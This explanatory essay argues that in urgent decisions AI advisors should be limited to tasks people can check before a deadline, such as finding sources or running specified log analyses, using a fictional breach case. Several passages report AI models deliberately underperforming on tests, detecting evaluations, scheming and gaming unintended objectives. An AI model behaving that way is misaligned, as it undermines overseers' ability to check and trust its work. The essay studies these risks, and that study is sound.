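# Limiting AI Advisors to Checkable Tasks in Urgent Decisions

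## What does it mean to let an AI advisor do only work that people can check?

An AI advisor is an AI system that supplies information, analysis or advice to people who make the decision themselves. Dermatologists have used such systems to judge skin lesions, and security teams use them to separate real intrusions from daily noise. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) describes the dominant arrangement for predictive AI, in which the system recommends a decision and a human expert accepts or rejects it. An AI advisor can also fetch a document or count log entries without recommending anything.

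An urgent decision, such as how a hospital team should treat a bleeding patient, is one that people must make within hours because waiting longer does harm or settles the matter by default. In that time, people can ask an AI advisor almost any question and get an answer in minutes, but they often cannot find out whether the answer is right before they have to decide.

Confinement is a rule for urgent decisions under which an AI advisor does only tasks whose outputs people can check before the deadline, and people do everything else. Checking means testing an output for error before anyone uses it. A task is checkable if a competent person can test its output in much less time than it would take to do the task unaided. For example, finding the one relevant log file among thousands may take an hour, but opening it to confirm it's the right one takes a minute.

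Limiting an AI advisor to checkable work can make sense even if the advisor might assess a risk better than the people it advises. If they can't tell before the deadline whether its assessment is better, they can only act on it by trusting the advisor. The rule is for people who think AI systems have not yet earned that trust.

### Ten hours to decide

Suppose a company's customers use its AI model. One morning, staff find signs in the logs that the model acted outside its permissions, perhaps by opening records that its settings should have blocked. Five staff members have ten hours to decide whether to suspend the model, restrict it or leave it running. The log entries might come from a real breach or only a mislabelled permission. Suspending the model would cut off customers who rely on it, but if it is misbehaving, leaving it running would give it more time to do so. The staff can ask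 a separate AI system for advice. This case and its figures are fictional.

| Task | What it involves here | Time without AI | Who does it under confinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding sources | Locating the relevant logs, permission settings and reports of earlier incidents | 8 person-hours | AI advisor, with people checking |
| Summarizing evidence | Condensing those records into a few pages | 12 person-hours | AI advisor, with people checking |
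| Running specified analyses | Counting and comparing events in the logs | 10 person-hours | AI advisor, with people checking |
| Assessing the overall risk | Judging how dangerous the model's behavior is, all things considered | 4 hours, all five together | People |
| Choosing | Suspend, restrict or leave running | 2 hours, all five together | People |

The staff can divide the 30 person-hours of groundwork among themselves, so it takes six hours. Judging the risk and choosing take another six, because all five have to be present. That makes twelve hours, two more than they have. To finish on time, they must cut the groundwork to 20 person-hours, including any time spent checking AI work.

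They could also meet the deadline by doing all the groundwork by hand, letting the AI advisor judge the overall risk in a few minutes, and spending two hours choosing. That plan takes about eight hours, and on a timetable it looks at least as good as using AI for the groundwork. Confinement still forbids it, because the staff could not test the AI's only contribution, its judgment of the overall risk.

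### What the AI may do and what people keep

A specified analysis is a calculation or data query for which people fixed the data, method and output format before the AI ran it. For example, they might tell the AI to "count the model's requests for closed records on each of the last 30 days, using the access log, and give the result as a table." A request to "look through the logs and tell us whether anything is wrong" is not a specified analysis, because it leaves the AI to decide what to look at and what counts as wrong.

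An overall judgment is a risk assessment or recommendation that weighs many considerations and cannot be checked quickly. Suppose the AI advisor reports that the risk is moderate and that the company should restrict the model. To check this, the staff would have to weigh the same evidence themselves, which is the four-hour job they hoped to avoid. So the AI may tell them how often the model asked for closed records, but the staff decide how worried to be about it.

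Researchers who study AI-assisted decisions have made a similar distinction for different reasons. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, imagines two friends with excellent judgment. Bluster always announces the right decision and then justifies it, while Prudence asks what you propose and gives you the evidence for and against it. Miller argues that most decision tools behave like Bluster and should behave like Prudence, a design he calls evaluative AI. He worries that a recommendation makes people fixate on one option and takes away their control over which options get examined. Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, have since proposed formal models of argument as a basis for such tools, so the idea is still under development.

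Under both evaluative AI and confinement, the AI should not give people the answer, but the two approaches can differ on what it may give them instead. Miller asks the AI to do things like list the evidence for and against suspending the model, while confinement permits that list only if the staff can check it in time. Miller also limits his proposal to infrequent decisions in which people have time to explore their options, and five people with ten hours have little time to do so.

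A similar division of labor appears in work that isn't urgent. *Making Sense of Animal-to-Human Drug Development Evidence* (2026) concerns research on how well animal results carry over to patients. Its participants wanted AI tools to make a first pass at gathering and organizing studies, but not to replace expert judgment. This suggests that urgency is only part of the case for keeping judgment with people, though a deadline does make it harder to recheck the work and correct a mistake.

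### Why AI help attracts when hours count

An AI advisor limited to checkable work can speed up the tasks that fill the early hours of an emergency. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, investigated an intrusion by automated agents. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff ran AI agents over a log of more than 17,000 recorded attacker actions. The agents reconstructed the timeline, extracted traces that identify the attack, mapped which credentials the attacker had touched, and separated real damage from decoy activity. The company reports that it did "in hours what would usually take days".

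That is the company's estimate of its own work, but anyone who has read logs by hand will find the size of the gap believable. Speed also matters more when an attacker acts at machine speed, because a human team that takes days may finish its analysis after the damage is done. Hugging Face mentions the need to match the adversary's speed for this reason.

Much of what those agents did would count as checkable. An investigator can check the timeline against the log at a given minute, or look up a credential to see whether the attacker used it. Telling damage from decoys is harder to check, because someone has to decide what the attacker was trying to do, and a log entry may not show that. Some of the output can therefore require judgment even in a job that sounds like pure record-keeping, and people who apply confinement have to notice where it does.

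### The AI may be wrong, or it may want something else

AI advisors make mistakes, and people are bad at spotting them. Berger and colleagues reanalyzed ten datasets, on subjects ranging from colonoscopy to fake hotel reviews, in which the AI was right 77% of the time. People could not distinguish well enough between its correct and incorrect advice. Several of those datasets are years old, and current systems may well err less often on the same tasks. A lower error rate would help, but it would not by itself let people identify the wrong answers. The tone of an answer doesn't help much either. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) observe in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that current models are prone to overconfidence even when they have their facts wrong.

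Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a suggestion from an automated system. It can lead people to follow bad advice, or to miss something because no alert prompted them. In *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), its nonbinding guidance for makers of medical software, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reasons that automation bias increases when a situation needs urgent action, because the user has too little time to consider other information.

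The other reason for distrust is that an AI advisor's aims may differ from those of the person it advises. Economists call this a principal-agent problem: someone delegates a task to an agent with different motives, who may then withhold information or act against the intent of the request. Tomašev and colleagues apply the idea to AI. They think most current AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but developers can still train a system toward an objective that differs from the one they intended, and the system may then score well in ways that defeat the purpose. Tomašev and colleagues also cite controlled experiments in which frontier models deliberately underperformed on tests and detected that they were being evaluated.

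The two worries call for different remedies. If honest error were the only danger, a long record of good advice on similar cases would be strong evidence that the advisor could be trusted. Such a record is weaker evidence about the advisor's aims, because a system that can recognize a test might behave well in tests and differently when a real decision depends on it. Checking is more useful here, because a staff member who opens the access log and recounts the requests will catch a false count whatever caused it. This matters more than usual in the running example, where the staff are asking one AI system whether another can be trusted.

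Even a loyal AI advisor can lack the judgment that a messy strategic question needs. *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, an essay from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, mostly sets aside the danger that AI systems are scheming, meaning secretly working against the people they serve. It still finds a hard problem in getting AI systems to do good work on open-ended questions that people cannot check.

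### Between refusing AI and deferring to it

The simplest alternative to limiting the AI to checkable work is to use no AI at all. In the example, this leaves the staff two clock hours short, so they must skip about a third of the groundwork or spend less time on judgment. If they make a mistake that they would have caught by reading one more incident report, it is a result of refusing AI, though nobody will ever attribute it to that refusal.

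Deference, at the other end, means acting on AI judgments without checking them. A Redwood Research essay uses the word for AI systems doing virtually all the work of building their successors, managing outside risks and making strategic decisions. The essay argues that as AI systems grow more capable, avoiding deference on more and more decisions will become uncompetitive and then infeasible. It also says, while acknowledging that it does not argue for this claim, that full deference is probably the best strategy available if people are badly rushed and cannot get more time, although it poses huge risks. People could also choose partial deference, trusting AI on some tasks without checking while doing the others themselves or checking the AI's work on them.

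Goldhaber, in *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, is more hopeful about advice at the highest level. He pictures truth-oriented AI advisors that share standards of reasoning, so that advisors and people can trust one another's conclusions. Such advisors would warn their users against an intelligence explosion, a runaway period of AI systems improving AI systems, if and only if it were a real danger. This role goes far beyond checkable work, because the advisors' value lies in their overall judgments. That value depends on the advisors deserving trust before anyone asks them.

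US law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions. One is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on it. The FDA holds that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails this condition because a clinician is unlikely to have time for the review. For example, the FDA focuses its oversight on software that assigns patients to a single course of care, for a clinician to review, when they have acute back pain after an injury and may need immediate treatment. Software that does the same for chronic low back pain can stay outside that focus.

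FDA keeps such software under regulatory oversight rather than ruling it out for urgent decisions, which moves some of the scrutiny to before the emergency. This is a serious alternative to confinement. Recommendations can also help under pressure. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that clinicians deciding on simulated trauma cases did significantly better than without AI only when they received recommendations along with information. But trauma care offers many cases to learn from. The children's hospital where that study began treats about 600 injured children a year in its resuscitation rooms. The case for confinement is strongest when there are few comparable incidents on which to test an advisor's judgment, as when a company's AI model may have broken its permissions.

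### Where the proposal comes from

The full rule applies to decisions due within hours, lists the tasks an AI advisor may do and leaves overall judgment to people. No published work appears to set out all of it. The closest proposal is a safety constraint that Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind call contract-first decomposition, under which a delegator hands over a task only if the outcome can be precisely verified. If the output would be too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the delegator keeps splitting the task until each piece fits an available test. However, the tests can be automatic, such as formal proofs or software checks, and the proposal covers delegation to AI agents in general rather than advice to people facing a deadline.

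The remaining parts come from three bodies of work that rarely address the same situation. Studies of human-AI decisions, including those by Miller, Mastrianni and Berger, measure or predict what people do with AI information and recommendations. Research on scalable oversight covers ways for people to supervise AI systems, such as having other AI systems criticize their work, when that work is too long or difficult for people to evaluate directly. The writing on deference, including work by Redwood Research and Goldhaber, concerns what would have to be true of an AI system before people could reasonably stop checking its work.

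## What makes an AI output quick to check, and why do risk assessments fail the test?

Confining AI advisors to checkable tasks depends on answers being easier to test than to produce. The AI researcher Jason Wei (2025) calls this difference the asymmetry of verification in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. In one of his examples, solving a sudoku means trying many candidates against the rules, but anyone can check a finished grid in a minute by looking for repeated digits. Another example, BrowseComp, is closer to what a team needs in an emergency. It is a set of test questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. Answering one often means going through hundreds of websites, but someone with a candidate answer can search for it directly and see whether it fits.

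Checking an output can also take as long as producing it, or longer. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them, and following someone else's data-processing code can take as long as writing your own. Fact-checking an essay may take longer than writing it. Martin Monperrus, a software researcher, says this has become a daily problem for journals and conferences, because an AI system can produce a full paper in minutes and each submission takes a reviewer hours. A company that asks for a 60-page risk report during an emergency could likewise spend the day checking it.

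Wei lists five conditions that make a task easy to verify: everyone agrees on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, a checker can test many solutions at once, the check closely tracks real quality, and it can rank solutions as well as pass or fail them. He offers them in support of his "verifier's law", the claim that the easier a task's solutions are to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do the task. Training involves scoring huge numbers of attempts, so testing many at once and ranking them matter a lot. Five people with one answer to check don't need to do either, but they do need to agree on what would count as right, and they need a check that takes minutes and rarely passes a bad answer.

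A task can be verifiable in training even if nobody can check the answer when they need it. *rethinking verifiability* distinguishes a coding task that comes with its own tests from a competition problem that people can verify only because they hold the answer key. Forecasting is an extreme case of the second kind. Developers can train a system on thousands of past questions whose outcomes they know, but someone who asks it this morning whether a model will do damage by tonight has no outcome to compare the answer with. An AI system could therefore become very good at forecasts that nobody can check in time, which weakens the argument that limiting AI advisors to checkable tasks loses little because AI will be best at those tasks anyway.

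### When checking is harder than producing

Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives an example of a task that is far harder to do than to check. If you multiply two 1,000-digit primes and show someone only the product, they have practically no hope of finding the primes, but you can check any answer they propose in a split second. Cook is willing to use an unreliable AI for tasks like this.

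John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, thinks people draw too broad a lesson from such cases. NP is a class of problems whose solutions are, roughly speaking, easy to verify, and most computer scientists believe that some of these problems are much harder to solve than to check. Wentworth points out that this belief concerns problems already selected for being easy to verify, so it is little evidence about other problems. His counterexample is the task of writing a computer program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops running. This is easy to do, since the program can just print a word and stop, but no general method can determine for every program whether it halts.

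A claim that is easy to produce can be hard to check unless supporting information comes with it. Suppose you multiply two large primes and tell someone that the result has exactly two prime factors. That takes you a moment, but they may have no practical way to confirm it. If you also give them the two primes, a computer can check the claim almost at once.

Critics of Wentworth's argument use this point. A checker doesn't have to determine whether every submitted program halts. If a program comes without a convincing demonstration that it halts, the checker can reject it and ask for one that obviously does. The producer has to show that the work is correct.

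This reply is weaker if the producer might be trying to deceive, because a deceiver will look for work that seems obviously right but isn't. The critics can answer that delegation requires only a reasonable chance of catching a deception. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth guesses that his fellow alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks verification is generally easy, and says that delegation would be fundamentally viable if it were.

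Letting people reject any output they can't check is a good rule under a deadline, but Wentworth is closer to the truth about how often it will leave them with nothing. The AI advisor takes a few minutes to produce another version, but people then have to spend time finding out whether they can check it. In the running example, judging and choosing take six of the ten hours, which leaves four for groundwork. If a staff member spends 40 minutes on each version before rejecting it, six versions use up all four hours. The team must then do without the work or accept something unchecked.

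Asking the AI again helps when a checkable version of its answer exists. If it gives a count of log entries without the query that produced it, the staff can ask for the query. But if they reject an overall judgment and ask again, they'll get another overall judgment. Confining the AI to checkable tasks rules out such requests before anyone spends time on them.

### What is there and what is missing

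Claims that something exists are usually quick to check. If the AI advisor finds that last year's incident report describes the same permission error, a staff member can open the report and find the passage. But if the AI reports that no other incident report matters, staff would have to search the rest to confirm it, which is the job they wanted the AI to do.

*P vs. NP for Dummies*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, describes a similar difficulty in mathematics. You can try possible proofs of a statement one after another, but if you haven't found one that works, you generally can't tell whether none exists or you just haven't searched far enough.

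People can check some claims that something is absent. "The access log for March contains no requests for closed records after midnight" is about one file, so anyone can test it by rerunning the search, even if the log failed to record some requests. "No other report matters" isn't limited to a known set of files. A report that matters might be in a folder nobody thought to include, and people may disagree about what matters. Finding one such report would refute the claim, but an hour of searching without finding one makes the claim only somewhat more likely.

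A single output often contains some claims that are quick to check and others that are not. A reader can compare the statements in a two-page summary with the records, but it is harder to check the implication that everything left out can safely be ignored. Similarly, a programmer can often quickly confirm a specific flaw that someone points out in a program, but confirming that the program has no flaws is much harder. A second AI system that criticizes the first can therefore be useful even if it doesn't show that it found every error.

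### Four ways to check

The quickest way to check an output is usually to inspect it, for example by opening the cited page or multiplying the proposed factors. This works when someone who knows where to look can tell a wrong answer from a right one.

They can also repeat the work and compare results. This catches errors that can't be seen by reading the output, such as a plausible but false total. It can take as long as the original job, unless a computer repeats the work or people repeat only a sample. It also misses any mistake that both attempts share. For example, if the staff chose the wrong log, two careful counts will give the same wrong number.

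Examining the process means finding out what the AI advisor did, such as which files it opened and which queries it ran. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) begins with the advice to ask a mechanic to put the replaced part in the trunk of your car. The old part is evidence that the mechanic replaced something, and a customer who can recognize a worn part may also learn whether the repair was necessary. Similarly, an automatic record of the AI's queries can show that it never opened the March log, but it can't show that the AI gave the log the right weight. The AI's own account of its reasoning is weaker evidence than the record, because the AI wrote it.

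The remaining method is to consult the advisor's track record, which is how often it was right about similar questions. This tests the advisor rather than the output. An advisor that was right 95 times in 100 has earned some trust, but its record doesn't show whether today's answer is wrong. Even a very good track record therefore doesn't count as a check under confinement.

### Why overall judgments resist checking

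Suppose the AI advisor reports a 25 percent chance that the breach is real and recommends suspending the model. The staff can check the facts it mentions, but they cannot tell from the figure itself whether it should have been 15 or 40 percent.

Even learning whether the breach was real would tell the staff little about which risk estimate was better. If one advisor said 20 percent and another said 30 percent, a real breach would favor the higher estimate by only three to two. The difference would probably become visible across a hundred similar cases, with about 20 real breaches expected under the lower estimate and about 30 under the higher, but the staff have only one case.

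The recommendation also depends on how bad each mistake would be. Suppose leaving a misbehaving model running does 10 units of harm, and suspending a harmless one does 2. If *p* is the chance that the breach is real, suspending is better when 10*p* is greater than 2(1 − *p*), or when *p* is above about 17 percent. At 25 percent, the company should suspend. But if a needless suspension does 5 units of harm, the threshold rises to about 33 percent, and at 25 percent the company should leave the model running. The staff can look up how many customers a suspension would cut off, but not how much those customers' losses should count against the harm from a breach. Wei's condition that everyone agrees on what a good solution is can therefore easily fail.

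A recommendation to suspend also implies that nobody has overlooked a better option. For example, the company might be able to leave the model running but cut off its access to records and assign someone to watch it. If neither the staff nor the AI thought of this, they won't find it by comparing the options already on the list.

The other ways to check an AI's risk judgment don't help either. Staff save no time if they repeat the judgment themselves. Examining the process can show which evidence the AI read, but staff doubt how it weighed that evidence. A track record needs comparable cases, and an unusual incident may not have any.

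Waiting doesn't necessarily show whether a risk assessment was right either. If the company suspends the model, it may never learn what the model would have done. If it leaves the model running and nothing happens, the staff may have judged well or been lucky.

### Advice as a credence good

Economists have studied this problem in the markets for car repairs and medical care. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, introduced the term "credence goods" for goods whose quality is expensive to judge even after purchase. Dulleck and Kerschbamer explain that a customer can see whether the problem has gone away, but often can't tell whether a cheaper repair would have fixed it. *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* adds that appearances can mislead either way. Brake shoes that a mechanic changed too early work perfectly well, while a wisdom tooth that was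 healthy at the last checkup may start to hurt. Like the working brake shoes, a quiet week after a suspension doesn't show that the suspension was needed.

Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, tested protections for buyers in an experiment with 936 participants. In some versions of the market, buyers could verify which quality they had received. In others, sellers had to provide a quality good enough to solve the buyer's problem, a requirement called liability. In theory, either protection should make the market efficient. In the experiment, liability had a crucial effect on efficiency, but letting buyers verify quality had a minor one at best. Competition among sellers lowered prices but did not raise efficiency when liability was absent. Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, built a theoretical model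 of similar markets and found that fraud persists despite competition.

The sellers in these studies could make money by cheating, which an AI advisor usually can't, so the results apply only loosely to AI. They still give reason to doubt that staff could make an overall judgment safe by seeing which records the AI consulted or by choosing among rival advisors. Liability is hard to reproduce here because somebody would have to establish afterwards that the advice wasn't good enough, which may be impossible for a one-off risk assessment.

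### Judging the advisor instead of the advice

People who can't test advice may still be able to learn something about whoever gave it. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asked how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree. His novices lack the time, money or ability to become experts before they must decide. A competent security team on a deadline can be a novice in this sense.

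Goldman considers five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals and credentials, signs of interest or bias, and track records. A ten-hour deadline affects them very differently.

Arguments are hard to check quickly. Only other experts can assess many of the claims an expert makes, so when experts disagree, a novice may have to judge them by how well each side answers the other. Goldman accepts that quick, smooth answers can be a sign of mastery, but he warns that skilled debaters can give them too. This sign is almost worthless with an AI advisor, because the AI can answer almost any objection quickly and fluently, whichever side it is on. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, doubts the sign's value even among people, because he expects well-prepared debaters to outshine genuine experts who aren't skilled at debate.

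The staff can get a second AI system's opinion in minutes, but the value of agreement depends on how independent the two systems are. Suppose an advisor raises the alarm in 80 percent of cases with a real breach and 20 percent of cases without one. If the staff initially thought a real breach was 50 percent likely, one alarm should raise their estimate to 80 percent. A second alarm from an advisor with the same error rates but independent errors should raise it to about 94 percent. If the second advisor always repeats the first one's answer, the estimate should stay at 80 percent.

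Goldman's general condition is that the second expert must be more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong. Two AI systems that learned from mostly the same text may share many of their errors, and the staff have no quick way to find out how many. Levy argues that it takes expertise to judge whether experts are suitably independent. Coady, in *When experts disagree* (2023), rejects Goldman's principle and thinks Goldman's formal argument relies on an illegitimate assumption, but he agrees that siding with the larger group is often a bad idea.

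The question may soon come up in ordinary office work. Cunningham (2025), in *LLM verification*, predicts that documents will carry checklists on which several AI models certify, for instance, that the factual claims are accurate. If the models share blind spots, their agreement would be weaker evidence than it appears.

Independent appraisals of the AI advisor are useful if someone made them before the emergency. The staff can read one in a few minutes, but they probably can't commission a good one in ten hours. The appraisal also has to cover the kind of judgment they want, because a good score in programming is weak evidence that the advisor can judge a breach.

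Evidence of interest or bias is the most usable kind on the day of an urgent decision. Goldman notes that it is often among the easier things for a novice to find, and he cites research on cancer drugs as an example. Unfavorable conclusions appeared in 38 percent of studies sponsored by nonprofit organizations, but in only 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. The staff can quickly find out whether their advisor comes from the developer of the model under suspicion, or is a version of the same model. Finding no such connection doesn't prove much, because a list of an AI system's owners won't show an aim the system picked up in training.

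Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise. Most people today can't say whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see for themselves. If someone's predictions keep coming true, a novice can recognize their expertise without sharing it. But Goldman notes that a juror can't leave the courtroom to research a witness's past performance. The staff are in a similar position unless somebody has already compiled the advisor's record on cases like theirs.

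Most of the useful evidence about the advisor has to exist before the emergency begins, because there won't be time to produce it afterward. Levy would add that relying on an evaluator's report means trusting the evaluator. He argues that criteria like Goldman's help people extend the trust they already have to new sources, and help least when people don't know whom to trust. A company that has worked with a good evaluator for years is better off than one that finds a report online during the emergency.

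### Checkable for whom?

How quickly an output can be checked depends so much on who checks it that sorting tasks into checkable and uncheckable may seem misleading. A security engineer may confirm in a minute that a permission is mislabelled, while a lawyer on the same team couldn't do it in an hour. Dulleck and Kerschbamer mention a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a physician or a physician's relative. Doctors' families may differ from other patients in other ways, but the result fits the idea that people with medical knowledge are harder to overtreat.

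Wei observes that preparing an answer key or a good set of tests can also make a slow check fast. Cunningham notes that mathematicians already check AI-written proofs with formal verification software, and that programmers check AI-written code with unit tests, which automatically test small parts of a program. A company that writes tests for its log queries during a quiet month can safely hand over more work to an AI in an emergency.

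The amount of output also matters. Monperrus's rule is "never pair an infinite producer with a finite checker." Two hundred claims that each take a minute to check take more than three hours in total, so a report can be impossible to check by the deadline even if every sentence is easy to check.

The distinction is still useful, because the staff only need to know what these five people can check today, not keep a permanent list of checkable tasks. They can estimate the checking time for each task and stop assigning work to the AI when the total exceeds the time they have. They will sometimes misjudge a borderline task, and wrongly treating it as uncheckable is usually the safer mistake.

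Overall judgments are also partly checkable, since an experienced engineer might spot an absurd risk assessment at a glance. That quick check is worth doing if an assessment already exists. But it misses plausible errors, which are the ones most likely to change the decision.

The table's grades for the five tasks apply to the company in the running example and assume that the checkers have the right skills. The checking times are illustrative, and those for the last two tasks are the combined hours of all five staff members.

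| Task | Time without AI | Time to check | Do errors show? | What a check can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding sources | 8 person-hours | About 1 person-hour | Yes, if a source is fake or irrelevant | Sources that the AI didn't find |
| Summarizing evidence | 12 person-hours | About 3 person-hours | Mostly, when people compare statements with the records | Omissions and misleading emphasis |
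| Running specified analyses | 10 person-hours | About 2 person-hours | Yes, if people can rerun the query or recount a sample | A badly chosen method, or events the log never recorded |
| Assessing the overall risk | 20 person-hours | About 20 person-hours, because people must redo it | Only if they are glaring | Wrong probabilities, hidden weights and overlooked dangers |
| Choosing | 10 person-hours | About 10 person-hours, because people must redo it | Rarely before the deadline, and perhaps never | Better options that nobody listed, and what would have happened otherwise |

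## Can people quickly check the sources and summaries an AI supplies?

In the running example, the staff have set aside about one person-hour to check the sources their AI advisor finds and three to check its summary of them. Suppose the summary has 60 citations. For each one, the staff can ask whether the source exists, supports the claim, and is represented fairly. They also need to ask whether the summary leaves out anything important.

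*When fluency outpaces provenance*, a paper on AI health misinformation, makes a similar distinction. It notes that a list of citations often shows only that the sources exist, and sometimes doesn't show even that. The remaining questions take longer to answer, as these illustrative times show.

| Question | What a person does | Time for 60 citations |
|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | Opens the link or file | 15 minutes, at 15 seconds each |
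| Does it support the claim? | Finds the relevant passage and compares it with the claim | 2 hours, at 2 minutes each |
| Is it represented fairly? | Reads enough of the source to see what qualifies the passage | 10 hours, at 10 minutes each |
| Is anything important missing? | Searches for sources the AI didn't cite | No natural end |

Checking that every source exists and supports its claim takes a little over two of the four person-hours. Checking every citation for fairness would take another ten person-hours, so the staff can do that for only a few citations.

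### Does the source exist?

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, sometimes invent sources, which researchers call hallucination. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) describes a test in which 13 models invented between 14 and 95 percent of the citations they produced, depending on the model.

Models that search the web seem to invent far fewer sources than models that don't. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested links from ten systems that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic offered in 2024 and 2025. They counted a link as invented if it didn't open and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy. By this measure, the systems invented 3 to 13 percent of their links. The archive is incomplete, so some of those pages may once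 have existed.

Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research had the highest rate of invented links. Deep research agents run many searches and write long reports with citations, and Gemini's supplied about 113 links per question. OpenAI's deep research agent invented only 3.5 percent of its links, so long reports don't have to contain many fake ones. On a separate set of expert questions, 8.5 percent of links from GPT-5.1 and 9.4 percent from Claude Sonnet 4.5 didn't open, although some of those pages had existed and gone offline. Claude's rate was 4 percent in mathematics and 17 percent in healthcare and medicine.

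Anyone can catch an invented source by looking it up, but many are published anyway. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched for the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million scientific papers. Some references had no match even before chatbots existed, so they counted only the increase since then. They estimate that papers from 2025 in the four collections they studied contain about 147,000 invented references. Most are scattered thinly across papers whose other references are real, so a reader can't avoid them by skipping a few obviously bad papers.

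The researchers also followed 2,241 biology preprints, which are papers that authors post online before a journal accepts them. About 85 percent of the invented references in the preprints were still there in the journal version. Each is an escaped error, meaning an error in AI work that remains after checking and reaches the people who rely on it. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026) reports a similar failure at ICLR, a major AI conference. Investigators sampled 300 submissions and found at least one AI hallucination in 60 of them. A scan by the detection company GPTZero found 50 submissions with invented citations that the peer reviewers had not flagged.

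Authors and reviewers usually have weeks, so references probably went unchecked less for lack of time than because nobody thought looking up every one was their job. A team in an emergency can avoid this by giving the job to a particular person or, better, to a program.

A failed search doesn't always mean the AI made up the source. In *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, only about 49 percent of the model's citations on orthopaedic guidelines matched the medical database PubMed in every detail. But a small typo counted as a mismatch, so some of the rest were real papers cited with a wrong detail. The test also didn't check whether the papers supported the recommendations, so a citation that matched perfectly could still have been useless to a surgeon.

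### Does the source support the claim?

A real source can have nothing to do with the sentence that cites it. To measure how often this happens, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, put 303 questions to nine public AI search and research tools. They split each answer into statements and had another AI model judge whether each source supported each statement. In the August 2025 results below, the middle column gives the share of citations whose source supported the statement, and the last column gives the share of relevant statements that none of the tool's listed sources supported.

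| Tool | Accurate citations | Statements without support |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 79.1% | 12.5% |
| YouChat deep research | 72.3% | 74.6% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 62.1% | 90.2% |
| Perplexity deep research | 58.0% | 97.5% |
| Gemini deep research | 50.3% | 53.6% |
| GPT-5 web search | 31.4% | 58.9% |

These numbers are rough. The AI judge's ratings matched those of human raters only moderately (a correlation of 0.62), and the paper gives Gemini's accuracy as 50.3 percent in one place and 40.3 percent in another. A statement with a bad citation may still be true and supported by a different source, but someone then has to find that source.

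Even the best result leaves people with a lot to check. GPT-5's deep research reports averaged about 142 statements with 1.4 citations each, or roughly 200 citations per report. At 79 percent accuracy, about 40 of those would be wrong. Finding them all would take a person more than six and a half hours at two minutes per citation.

Perplexity's two figures are consistent because it made only about one citation for every five statements. More than half of its citations could therefore be accurate even though almost none of its statements had support. People who check only the citations will miss the uncited statements. Under confinement, the staff should tell the AI advisor to cite a source for every factual statement, and they should strike out any that lacks one.

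In *Med-V1* (2026), human experts answering medical questions made an average of 10.3 cited claims per answer, while GPT-5 made between 18.6 and 36.3 on the same questions, depending on the required citation style. Even if the AI were as accurate per claim as the experts, a doctor would have roughly two to three and a half times as many claims to check. A working link is also weak evidence that a source supports the answer. *When fluency outpaces provenance* cites SourceCheckup, a test of medical answers in which valid links did not guarantee that the sources fully supported the answer, even for models that retrieved documents before answering.

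All these tools are at least a year old, and newer ones may well do better. But *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (August 2026) still describes citation support in current deep research systems as poor. It studies systems in which an agent called the orchestrator coordinates several AI agents that share the research. Every stage produced hallucinations in the system with smaller models, while the main problem in the two systems with stronger models was citation errors by the orchestrator. As models improve, checking that a linked page exists may therefore catch fewer of the remaining errors, and people will have to read the page.

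### Is the source represented fairly?

A summary can misrepresent a source even when the source is real and supports the sentence that cites it. Suppose an incident report includes the sentence "This permission error exposed customer records in two earlier cases," and the AI advisor writes, "This permission error exposes customer records." A hurried checker would probably accept the summary, although it presents two cases as a general rule.

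Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, looked for overgeneralization in AI summaries of scientific work. The models included versions of ChatGPT, Llama and DeepSeek from early 2025 or before. In a direct comparison, the odds of a broad generalization were 4.85 times as high in AI summaries as in summaries written by people. This doesn't mean AI summaries were five times as likely to overgeneralize. If 20 percent of human summaries did so, for example, an odds ratio of 4.85 would put the AI figure at about 55 percent, nearly three times as high.

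Newer models in the study tended to do worse than older ones. Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* reports that chatbots were also twice as likely to overgeneralize when asked to be accurate as when asked for a simple summary. The trend among models may have reversed since early 2025, but a team shouldn't assume that telling a chatbot to be careful solves the problem.

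There is also good evidence on news, partly because journalists can judge how a summary has changed their own reporting. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists at 22 public broadcasters rate 2,709 answers that the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave in May and June 2025. About 45 percent of the answers had at least one significant problem. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31 percent, followed by accuracy problems at 20 percent and missing context at 14 percent.

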